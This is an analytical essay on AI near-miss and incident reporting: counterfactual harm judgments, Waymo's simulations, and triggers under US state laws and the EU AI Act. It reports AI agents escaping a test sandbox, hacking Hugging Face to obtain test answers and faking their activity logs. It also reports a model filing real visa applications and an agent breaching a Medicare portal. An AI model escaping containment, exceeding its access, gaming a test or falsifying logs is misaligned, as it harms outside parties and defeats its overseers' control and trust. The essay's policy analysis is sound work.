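# Who Should Decide Whether an AI Near Miss Would Have Caused Harm

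## What a "would have caused harm" judgment is

A near miss is an event that caused no harm but would or could have done so without an intervention or luck. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long collected reports of near misses, and governments are now writing rules for reporting the failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of those rules depend on harm that did not occur, so somebody has to judge what would have happened. The first person to make that judgment usually works for the company that built the system.

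Late one night in 2019, in the Phoenix area of Arizona, a car drove the wrong way down a lane towards a self-driving car belonging to Waymo, the driverless taxi company. A trained operator behind the wheel switched off the automated mode and took over, and the two cars never touched. Waymo then simulated what its car would have done without the operator. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports that in the simulation the software detected the oncoming car, braked fully and stopped in its lane, but the other car struck it at 29 mph, hard enough that Waymo expected an airbag to go off.

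That result depends on Waymo's assumption, based on how the other car moved, that its driver was badly impaired or tired and would have taken no evasive action. An alert driver might have avoided the collision. Schwall and colleagues, writing for Waymo, describe simulations of this kind as "informative, but not definitive".

Waymo had made a counterfactual judgment, a judgment about what would have happened if one stated thing had been different. In this case, that thing was the operator's takeover.

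### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, classifies cases mainly by whether harm occurred. Its report *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" any of these. Near misses count as hazards, so the category includes both the wrong-way encounter in Arizona and a flaw in a car's braking software that has not yet affected anyone.

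*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a study of reporting in nine American industries, counts near misses as incidents, alongside events that did harm. It defines a hazard as a condition of the system that must interact with the outside world before an incident can follow. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists the boundary between a realised incident and a near miss among the field's unsolved problems. The OECD's narrower definition of "incident" is more useful here because it separates events with a victim from events without one.

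Definitions also differ in how strict they are. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004), a study of American health care, defines a near miss as an act or omission that "could have harmed the patient" but did not, whether through chance, prevention or mitigation. The Waymo case easily meets that standard, because a car coming head-on could have hit the Waymo car whoever was in control. Saying that it would have hit the Waymo car requires a claim about what the software and the other driver would have done over the next few seconds, which may be wrong.

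*Patient Safety* also describes the sequence that most of these definitions assume. An initial failure creates a dangerous situation, the built-in defences do not deal with it, and then an informal recovery, mainly by people who notice in time, prevents harm. Making the counterfactual judgment means removing the recovery and working out how the sequence would have ended. This is harder when luck prevented the harm, because there is no single act to remove.

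### Why anyone collects near misses

Near misses are much more common than serious accidents. The Institute of Medicine puts near misses in various industries at 7 to 100 times as frequent as events that did harm. Wei and Heim cite an estimate of up to 300 times, and a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% did major harm. A single hospital department sees too few catastrophes to learn much from them, but it can fairly quickly build a file of near misses that also records how people caught the errors.

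Safety experts tend to be too sure that lessons from near misses apply to real accidents. The idea that the two share causes dates from the 1930s and was based on anecdote for decades. When the Institute of Medicine reviewed it in 2004, the only solid support came from railway data, in which near misses appeared to involve largely the same failures as accidents with injuries or damage. A study of medication errors gave a mixed result. Ignorance about the drugs contributed to both near misses and injuries, but staff were more likely to carry out a modest overdose than a massive one, so modest errors more often caused harm. If that pattern is general, a collection of near misses overrepresents blatant errors relative to subtle ones. *Making the most of near misses in general practice* (2022) also points out that some catastrophes may be inevitable in a system as complex as health care, however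 diligently people study near misses.

For AI, the claim is hard to test because the data are missing. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses. Existing catalogues of AI failures draw on media reports, as Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties has complained, and journalists seldom hear about near misses, although the companies involved do.

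### Four roles and one company

Settling whether an event counts as a near miss involves four jobs. Someone holds the evidence, such as sensor logs and the exact version of the software. Someone makes the initial decision on whether to classify the event as a near miss. An adjudicator, who may be a person or a body, makes the classification that stands unless someone overturns it. An outside auditor checks a sample of classifications, including some for events that nobody reported.

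In the Arizona case, Waymo did the first three jobs itself. It held the logs, replayed the event with its own software and proprietary model of how human drivers react, graded the severity, and included the result in the count it published. To its credit, the assumption it chose added a collision to that count. But different organizations can do these jobs. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007) describes how the Danish aviation authority, where Christensen was a director, handled the reports it received. The authority's analysis staff classified each report first, a specialist then made the final classification, and neither worked for the airline.

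A developer, meaning the company that built or operates the system, has a stake in the answer. If it classes an event as harmless, the regulator may never learn of it. How much this matters depends on the reporting trigger, the condition in a rule that makes an event reportable. Triggers can be narrow. For example, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover even the 2026 hack by OpenAI's systems.

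Companies in other industries have used this kind of discretion to avoid reporting problems. Wei and Heim recount how American carmakers, when the rules on handing over defect documents were unclear, denied to the road safety regulator that defects existed or affected safety. One later recalled cars for the problem it had denied. They also describe state laws that excused companies from reporting stolen data if the data were encrypted, which companies used to stay silent even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Those defects and thefts had happened, and outsiders had some chance of finding them, but a near miss leaves no injured person to contradict the company.

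But a first classification can be wrong without a bad motive. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes reports to the US Food and Drug Administration whose filed category does not match the written account. Only two of the events it examined were labeled "death". Both involved a blood glucose monitor, and according to the written accounts, something other than the device caused both deaths. If reporters can misfile something as definite as a death, they will surely misfile near-collisions too.

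### The case for the developer

There are still good reasons to let the developer make the first judgment. Replaying the wrong-way encounter requires the recorded sensor data, the software that was running that night and engineers who understand both. Waymo had all three. An outside body would have to ask for the data and software, and then for help interpreting them.

Analysis also takes time, even for the company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that a deadline that assumes a finished analysis will produce premature and unreliable reports. That is a fair argument against demanding a final answer in the first week, but a weaker one against giving any notice that early, since a company can file a short notice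 and amend it later, as Wei and Heim suggest for severe incidents.

How much of the relevant data a developer has depends on the system. A car's sensors record nearly everything that bears on whether it would have crashed. A company that runs a chatbot may see a user get help with a weapon but not know what the user did next. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) identifies a class of such cases, in which the developer observes the triggering event but any harm happens outside its systems.

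Another worry is that scrutiny discourages reporting. The best-known figures come from Denmark, where a 1997 freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal what was in its occurrence reports. Operators protested, and by 1998, according to Christensen, the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level. Parliament changed the law in 2001. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) records that flight reports rose by more than 75% over the first two years after that. Some of the increase may be recovery from the earlier drop.

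This offers developers limited reassurance. Parliament removed publicity and the threat of prosecution, but the new Danish system was compulsory and every report still went to an outside regulator. The change reassured individuals such as pilots, who feared for themselves, and a large company may weigh these risks differently. Purely voluntary schemes also have a mixed record. The American aviation scheme, which NASA runs so that reports do not go straight to the regulator, has received over two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim note that when the railway regulator copied it, 23 of some 800 railway companies joined.

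### Two ways to be wrong

A developer can miss a near miss by classifying an event as harmless when a sound analysis would show it was a near miss, or raise a false alarm by classifying an event as a near miss when it would have ended harmlessly anyway.

False alarms take up the developer's staff time and may bring bad press. The regulator also has to read them, and too many make the important reports hard to find. The Frontier Model Forum relies heavily on this point in arguing that reporting of near misses should mostly be voluntary. The Forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, but Wei and Heim, who have no such stake, also warn against setting thresholds so low that the system receives more reports than it can handle.

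Failing to recognize a near miss mostly hurts whoever is in the way next time and other developers whose systems have the same flaw. It also hurts the company if the next event is an accident, but only later, and that accident may never happen.

This matters even when everyone is honest. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence, that an event really was a near miss, let *M* be the loss from missing it, and let *F* be the loss from a false alarm. Reporting is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). Suppose the loss to society from a miss is nine times the loss from a false alarm. Then any event with more than a 10% chance of being a near miss is worth reporting. But if the developer bears the whole loss from a false alarm and only a ninth of the loss from a miss, its own threshold is 50%, and it can honestly classify every event between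 10% and 50% as harmless. If the rule doesn't set a threshold, developers will tend to use the one that minimizes their own losses.

False alarms are also more likely to be discovered than missed near misses. A false alarm goes to a regulator, where someone may notice that it was nothing, while the record of a missed near miss stays inside the company.

Good criteria are of limited help. Gomez and colleagues assessed ten incidents against eight criteria for deciding which events call for an international response. One was an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, where the realised harm rated 2 to 3 on a five-point scale but could have reached 4 or 5. It met the near-miss criterion, which triggered an alert. Another incident, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, was classified as "discard", although Gomez and colleagues themselves label it a near miss.

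### Audited, reproduced, contested

An outsider can test a classification in three ways, each with different requirements. For an audit, the outsider needs access to the events the developer ruled harmless as well as those it reported, because reported events alone can reveal false alarms but not missed near misses.

Reproduction means that a second party reaches the classification again from the preserved evidence, without knowing the first answer. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, acknowledges that the review of its labels was not independent, because the reviewer could see them. The preserved evidence also has to include the tools. Schwall and colleagues expect that future versions of Waymo's models may give different outcomes for the same events, so a second analyst with a newer model could disagree with the first without either having made a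 mistake. Agreement between analysts doesn't confirm the assumptions they share. If two analysts both assume that the wrong-way driver was impaired, both will find a collision, but their agreement is no evidence about the driver.

Contesting a classification means disputing it before someone who can change it. To do that, a challenger must first know that the encounter took place. In the Arizona case, a challenger might accept everything in Waymo's log and still argue that the other driver would have swerved at the last second. Rerunning the simulation on the same settings would not settle this, so the adjudicator would have to decide whether the simulation's assumption about the other driver was reasonable.

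## How reporting rules decide which near misses count

Whether a near miss would have caused harm matters to a regulator only if a reporting trigger depends on it. Most of the triggers that legislatures have written for AI depend on harm that happened, so a company that has had a near miss usually has nothing to report and does not have to judge what would have happened.

### The American state laws

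California enacted the first of these laws, *SB 53*, in September 2025. It requires developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, to report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws define a critical safety incident using the same four categories.

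Three of the categories require actual harm. One covers theft, alteration or unauthorized access involving a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and another covers loss of control of a model, but both apply only if death or bodily injury results. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The laws use "catastrophic risk" only for a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in property damage. Under this wording, a company has nothing to report if thieves have copied its model but not yet used it, or if it loses control of a model and regains it the next day with nobody hurt.

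The remaining category, deception, does not require harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The last condition requires the company to judge whether the event shows that a catastrophe has become more likely, which is a different question from whether this event would have caused harm. A company might learn a lot about future risk from deception in a sealed laboratory that never endangered anyone. It might also learn nothing new about catastrophes from a model that nearly killed someone through a fault its engineers already understood.

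The laws require faster notice, within 24 hours, when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In California, this duty arises only when a critical safety incident poses the risk, so the event must first fit one of the four categories. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, describe the California rule too broadly, as covering "any accident" that poses such a risk.

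Earlier versions of the California and New York laws would have covered many near misses, but both states settled on versions that cover few. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments added the condition that stolen weights or loss of control must result in death or bodily injury. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that New York's first version covered events suggesting that a model *could* cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request. The National Law Review lists other examples, including the escape of model weights and critical failures of technical controls. New York's legislature then repealed that version and adopted California's categories.

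The developer is the first to decide whether an event meets the definition, and its report must explain why the event qualifies. In *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, California's emergency office also invites the public to file reports, but by law it need only review those from developers. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. Staying silent could therefore be expensive, but only if somebody finds out.

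### The European rules

The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents". Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An event therefore counts only if one of these outcomes occurs. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the European Commission interprets the definition the same way in its draft guidance.

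This definition still involves a counterfactual, because "leads to" is a causal claim. If a patient dies after a diagnostic system fails, somebody has to ask whether the patient would have lived had the system worked, but the death gives relatives and doctors a reason to ask.

Article 73 places the reporting duty on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The duty's first purpose, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), is to give authorities early warning of harmful patterns. That purpose is hard to reconcile with a definition that covers only incidents that cause harm. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) reports that the Commission consulted on the draft until 7 November 2025. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according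 to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes its requirement that developers of the most powerful ones "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" information about serious incidents. The reports go to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives these as five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

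The European rules come closest to covering near misses in their treatment of security breaches, because a breach can end before it harms anyone. The Commission has also said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance isn't binding. According to TNW, there is "no obvious reporting clock" when a model does something unintended that has no concrete consequence.

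### The medical device rule

Under American medical device law (21 CFR Part 803), a manufacturer must sometimes report a malfunction that harmed no one. The duty applies if someone would be likely to die or suffer a serious injury, at least partly because of the device, "if the malfunction were to recur" in it or in a similar one that the manufacturer sells. For example, a manufacturer would probably have to report an infusion pump that stopped without warning, even if a nurse noticed at once and the patient was fine.

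This wording requires the manufacturer to judge what this type of malfunction would be likely to do if it happened again, rather than what would have happened to that patient had the nurse been elsewhere. That is easier to answer from engineering data, but it leaves open how much of the original situation should be assumed to recur with the malfunction. For example, if the next nurse is just as attentive, the next patient may be fine too.

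Here too, the manufacturer first decides whether a malfunction must be reported. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but they need not report malfunctions that hurt nobody. A manufacturer may decide not to report a malfunction if someone qualified to make a medical judgment, such as a physician or a biomedical engineer, could reasonably conclude that a recurrence would be unlikely to do serious harm. It must keep the information behind that decision on file, so an inspector can later review the cases it ruled out. The reporting provisions of the state AI laws have no equivalent.

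| Rule | Must harm have occurred? | What the company must judge about harm that did not occur | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois: weights, loss of control, catastrophe | Yes | Nothing | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the others |
| California, New York and Illinois: deception | No | Whether the event demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Same |
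| EU AI Act: serious incident | Yes | Nothing | For general-purpose models, "without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice: cybersecurity breach | No, only a breach | Nothing | 5 days |
| US device rule: malfunction | No | Whether a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury | 30 days |

None of these triggers depends on the kind of judgment Waymo made about the wrong-way driver, that this particular event would have caused harm without the intervention. The device rule comes closest, but it concerns harm from the next event of the same type.

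### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. As Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of agents built on two models, one of them unreleased, in an isolated environment with some safety filters turned off. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without any instruction to do so. They carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

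The event did cause some harm, because the agents broke into the servers of a company that had no part in the test. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) therefore labels it an incident, while noting that the agents stole no customer data. The same event can be an accident at one scale of harm and a near miss at a much larger one, and the state laws mostly address very large harms.

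On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing of state legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. His office later told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That fairly describes the law as written, but it is less clear whether Snow was right about this incident.

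Arnold and Llerena work through each part of the definition. The three categories that require harm don't apply, because nobody was injured and the financial loss was limited. The remaining category is deception, which has three conditions.

For the incident to count, the agents must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this arguable. The agents had got past their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they might only have been using every available means to solve the task, and public accounts didn't show whether they had tried to hide anything. The evidence of deception grew stronger in late August, when METR, an evaluation group that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

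The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The agents were in an evaluation, but Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI designed it to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. This seems right, but the exclusion is easy to read too broadly. Mission Local itself summarizes the law as covering incidents that "happen outside of an evaluation", without mentioning that the evaluation must be designed to elicit the deception for the exclusion to apply.

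The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena observe that most improvements in AI models increase what could go wrong, and they regard the break-in as far from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. The argument that the break-in meets the condition deserves more weight than they give it. The break-in was both a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct that the statute lists as able to lead to a catastrophe. But it was small, and informed people can disagree about whether agents that do this on a small scale make a large-scale version materially more likely.

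An event must meet all three conditions to qualify, so doubt about any of them lowers its chance of qualifying. Suppose a company's lawyers put the chances of meeting them at 80%, 90% and 40%. If those chances are independent, the event has about a 29% chance of qualifying. That is above society's 10% threshold but below the company's 50% threshold in the earlier example, so the company could honestly decide not to report it.

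OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a "serious incident" arguably doesn't cover the break-in, since it led to no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Their reading looks closer to the wording of Article 3(49), but the argument that OpenAI had to report is stronger if the Commission's non-binding guidance on cybersecurity breaches carries weight.

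There is also a dispute about whether the Act covers unreleased models. TNW notes that Article 55's duties apply once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal research model it never released. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that unreleased models may still fall under the Act. If she is wrong, Article 55 would exclude many of the most capable systems, because companies often use their newest models internally before releasing them.

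OpenAI's filings do not make clear which incidents must be reported. The company filed a report with the EU about agents that had hijacked a German wiki, although TNW found that nothing was stolen and that nobody had demonstrated measurable harm. It filed no formal report on the RubyGems security incident, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating the cases differently, but an outsider could not have predicted from Article 3(49) which one it would report.

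Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. Stegmüller, in *Hugging-Face-Hack*, describes the step as only a demand that OpenAI and Anthropic provide detailed information.

### Reports that depend on their own findings

Arnold and Llerena's broader complaint is that the state laws get the order of events wrong. It usually takes an investigation to find out whether a model deceived its developer or whether an incident points to greater danger, and the report is supposed to enable the government to start one. The purpose of reporting is to produce this information, they argue, "not to require that it be known before a report is ever sent". *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* had already raised a similar problem in Europe, where companies need a uniform threshold for seriousness to know what to report,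 but authorities need reports to work out that threshold.

The timing of the Hugging Face case supports the objection. Snow told legislators that the hack fell short of the threshold. About two weeks later, METR published its finding on the faked logs, which bears directly on deception. METR could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it to. Without Hugging Face's disclosure, the state might have had nothing to classify. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents breached, and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already require reports.

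The objection is weaker when applied to the developer than to the state. OpenAI had its agents' logs and could read them without filing a report. A rule could reasonably require a company to investigate first and then report what it finds, which is roughly what the Frontier Model Forum wants. But a company that must report only after reaching a damaging conclusion has a reason to delay reaching one. Arnold and Llerena similarly point out that if only a risk assessment can trigger a duty to report, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company does better by skipping them or doing them badly.

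Even a company that intends to tell the authorities can wait too long. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month before telling the government, in an email to a general public inbox. It later apologized and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

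New York and Illinois have partly dealt with this. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of a critical safety incident. Under New York's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72-hour deadline can also run from when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. All three states let companies amend their reports. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the EU Code of Practice calls for an initial report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

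These provisions let a company report before it is certain, but it must still reasonably believe that the event demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Two reasonable engineers can look at the same logs and disagree about whether it does.

### Observable triggers

The alternative is to make companies report events they can recognize without judging what might have followed. A rule might cover any case where a model reaches a computer outside its test environment without permission, or alters its own logs. OpenAI could have applied the first criterion as soon as it traced the intrusion to its agents, without assessing catastrophic risk.

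Arnold and Llerena would move the law in this direction. They want developers to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows, and they suggest adding failures of safety and security and signs of advanced capability in areas such as biology and hacking. Some of their suggestions would still require judgment. They include "unexpected" information, for example, and a company can usually claim that it partly expected what happened. They acknowledge that loss of control is also hard to define.

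Under European data protection law, the event that triggers reporting is mostly observable. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026) explains that unauthorized access to personal data is a breach whatever its consequences, even without a human attacker. The company must notify the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It therefore still has to make a judgment about harm if it wants to avoid reporting, whereas a Californian developer has no duty to report until it has made such a judgment. The European arrangement can also fail, since the American companies that didn't report thefts of encrypted data were relying on a similar exemption.

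An observable trigger postpones the counterfactual judgment until someone outside the company knows of the event and can ask questions. That outsider then has to sort the reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, treats the triage of incident information as one of the main choices California must make in implementing the law.

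Sorting incidents could take a lot of work. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents of misaligned behavior by AI systems, many of which would be small. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself told the government. A rule covering unauthorized actions on outside systems would have required the company to report this, but the rule would also need to specify whether to file one report or 20.

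A large number of reports is manageable if most of them are short. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring urgent notice only for the most severe incidents and letting companies report the rest periodically, in aggregated and anonymous form. They would also let regulators drop types of event from the list once everyone understands them. In California, a report needs little more than a date, a short description, and the reasons the event qualifies, and it is exempt from the state's public records law. An unnecessary report is therefore a fairly small burden on the developer. Most of the burden falls on the agency that reads it, which is a reason to fund the agency properly.

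Gaming worries me... no reporting system escapes it.

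## Stating the counterfactual question precisely

After a regulator learns of an event, someone still has to decide whether it was a near miss. Two people who accept everything in the log can still disagree about this because they are answering different questions.

In an invented case, a self-driving car is travelling at 15 metres per second, about 34 mph, with another car 12 metres behind. The software misclassifies a plastic bag as an obstacle and brakes hard. The test driver, who has already seen the bag, presses the accelerator 0.3 seconds later, which cancels the braking, and the cars don't collide.

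### "Could", "would" and "again"

When a car's software brakes needlessly for a bag, three people may judge the event differently and all be right. One engineer calls it a near miss because the car behind could have hit the stopped car. Her colleague simulates the scene, finds that the driver behind would have stopped in time, and calls it harmless. Their manager cares less about that driver because the software will brake for the next bag too, and next time a truck may be following more closely.

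The answer to "Could it have caused harm?" is yes if there was one plausible route to harm, as in the Institute of Medicine's definition of a near miss. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* explains that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks for accident "precursors", which are events that could result in core damage "when combined with one or more postulated events", such as equipment failures or human errors. The "could" test rules out little, because with enough postulated failures, an ordinary lane change could have killed somebody.

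The question "Would it have caused harm?" is about one occasion, with a particular gap and a particular driver behind. It differs from "Would it cause harm if it happened again?", which is about a type of event and has an answer that averages over everyone who might be behind the car next time. Hard braking on an empty road endangers nobody on the day, but it may still be a serious fault by the second question. The American device rule uses the second question.

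Official guidance does not always separate the risk in an event from the risk of a similar event in future. In its training slides, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, separates them by telling analysts to look at the safety barriers that remained in the event itself, not at future risk. But the UK Ministry of Defence's *Perceived Severity*, guidance for people filing safety reports, asks for the risk "you faced, or another individual in your position may face". It also tells them to score a worse outcome if a common scenario, such as a different phase of flight, could have produced one. Two honest pilots following this guidance could easily give the same event different scores.

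For language models, researchers can distinguish quite precisely between what a particular run would have written if its input had been different and what similar runs tend to write. A model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with some randomness. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that adds a random number to each candidate token's score and picks the highest total. An analyst who has the original random numbers can change the input and replay them to estimate what this run would have written. Repeated reruns of an AI agent use fresh random numbers, so they measure what such runs tend to write. If nobody stored the original numbers, the method in *Gumbel Machine* (2026) recovers numbers that would have produced the observed text. The answer about a particular run still depends partly on a convention, because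 other ways of generating the randomness fit the same token probabilities and can give a different counterfactual.

### What a written question must fix

Choosing "would" still leaves a lot open. A question that two analysts can answer separately and compare has to settle six things:

- Which intervention the analyst removes. Taking away the press on the accelerator could mean that the test driver never reacts, or that she reacts a second later.
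- What stays as it was. This normally includes the speeds, the gap, the road surface and the version of the software.
- How other people and safeguards respond. The driver behind may brake, swerve or be looking at a phone, and that car may have an automatic emergency brake.
- The time horizon. In the plastic bag case, a simulation that ended less than two seconds after the braking began would show no contact, however slow the driver behind was. Someone who steals an AI model may not use it for a year.
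- The severity. A scraped bumper and a broken neck are both harm. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024) tells analysts to use the most credible accident outcome, which is often milder than the worst one.
- The probability threshold. Rules usually put this in words. The device rule uses "likely", while a University of Texas hospital policy, UTMB's *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition*, includes malfunctions whose chance of killing or seriously injuring someone on recurrence is "not remote". A 5% chance might well be "not remote" without being "likely".

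### The formula and a worked example

With those choices made, the analyst has to estimate one probability:

*P*(harm | do(no intervention), evidence up to that moment)

*P* is the probability, and "harm" means harm of at least the stated severity within the stated time. The vertical bar means "given". The evidence is everything known about the situation up to the intervention, such as the speeds, the gap and whether the driver behind was already braking.

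The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means that the analyst switches the intervention off in a model and lets the rest run, rather than looking up occasions when nobody intervened. Test drivers mostly leave the car alone when nothing is wrong, so those occasions will nearly all have ended safely. The analyst can learn very little from them about what happens when a driver fails to act in a dangerous situation.

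Suppose both cars in the plastic bag case brake at 6 m/s². Without the test driver's action, the front car stops in 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres. The car behind needs the same distance plus 15 metres for every second its driver takes to react. With a gap of 12 metres, it hits the front car if its driver takes more than 12/15 = 0.8 seconds to react.

An analyst who assumes a reaction time of 0.7 seconds finds that the car behind stops 1.5 metres short of the front car. Another who assumes 1.0 second finds that it hits the front car at 6 m/s, about 13 mph. Both use the same log and the same physics, but they classify the event differently because they assumed different reaction times, which neither observed.

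It is more honest to use a range of reaction times. Suppose they follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a median of 0.9 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.3. The 0.8-second limit is then ln(0.8/0.9)/0.3 = −0.39 standard deviations from the median, so about 65% of drivers would be slower. Schwall and colleagues suggest improving Waymo's simulations by assigning probabilities to a range of human responses. They also point out that the simulations can err in either direction, since one that shows no contact may not have accounted for a driver being distracted at the critical moment.

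A 65% chance of contact is a near miss under a threshold of 10% or 50% and harmless under one of 80%. Changing a single assumption can also move the event across the line:

| What the analyst assumes | Chance of harm | 10% threshold | 50% threshold | 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any contact counts; median reaction 0.9 s | 65% | Near miss | Near miss | Harmless |
| Any contact counts; median reaction 0.7 s | 33% | Near miss | Harmless | Harmless |
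| Only contact at 6 m/s or more counts; median 0.9 s | 36% | Near miss | Harmless | Harmless |
| Any contact counts; median 0.9 s; test driver acts only at 0.7 s, with the driver behind still not braking | 82% | Near miss | Near miss | Near miss |

The last row shows why the formula should include the evidence. If the driver behind hasn't braked after 0.7 seconds, that driver can't be one of the quickest to react.

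The shorter median might describe a skilled, attentive driver instead of a typical one. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) makes that choice explicitly. Its method estimates the chance that such a driver fails to prevent a collision, repeating the simulation until it is fairly certain whether that chance is above or below a set threshold, up to a limit of 100 runs. This limit can leave close cases unsettled. If the true chance is 65%, 100 runs will usually produce between 55 and 75 collisions, which is enough to show that the chance is above 50% but not whether it is above 60% or 70%.

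### What the data can settle

Suppose a rear camera shows that the driver behind began to brake 1.0 second after the brake lights came on. If that driver would have reacted just as slowly had the front car kept braking, the cars would certainly have collided. The formula still gives 65%, because this evidence arrived after the intervention.

Pearl's probability of necessity (PN) instead starts from the known outcome. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as the probability that an event *y* would not have occurred without *x*, given that both occurred. For a near miss, *x* is the intervention and *y* is the safe ending, so PN is the probability that harm would have followed without the intervention, given that somebody intervened and nobody was hurt.

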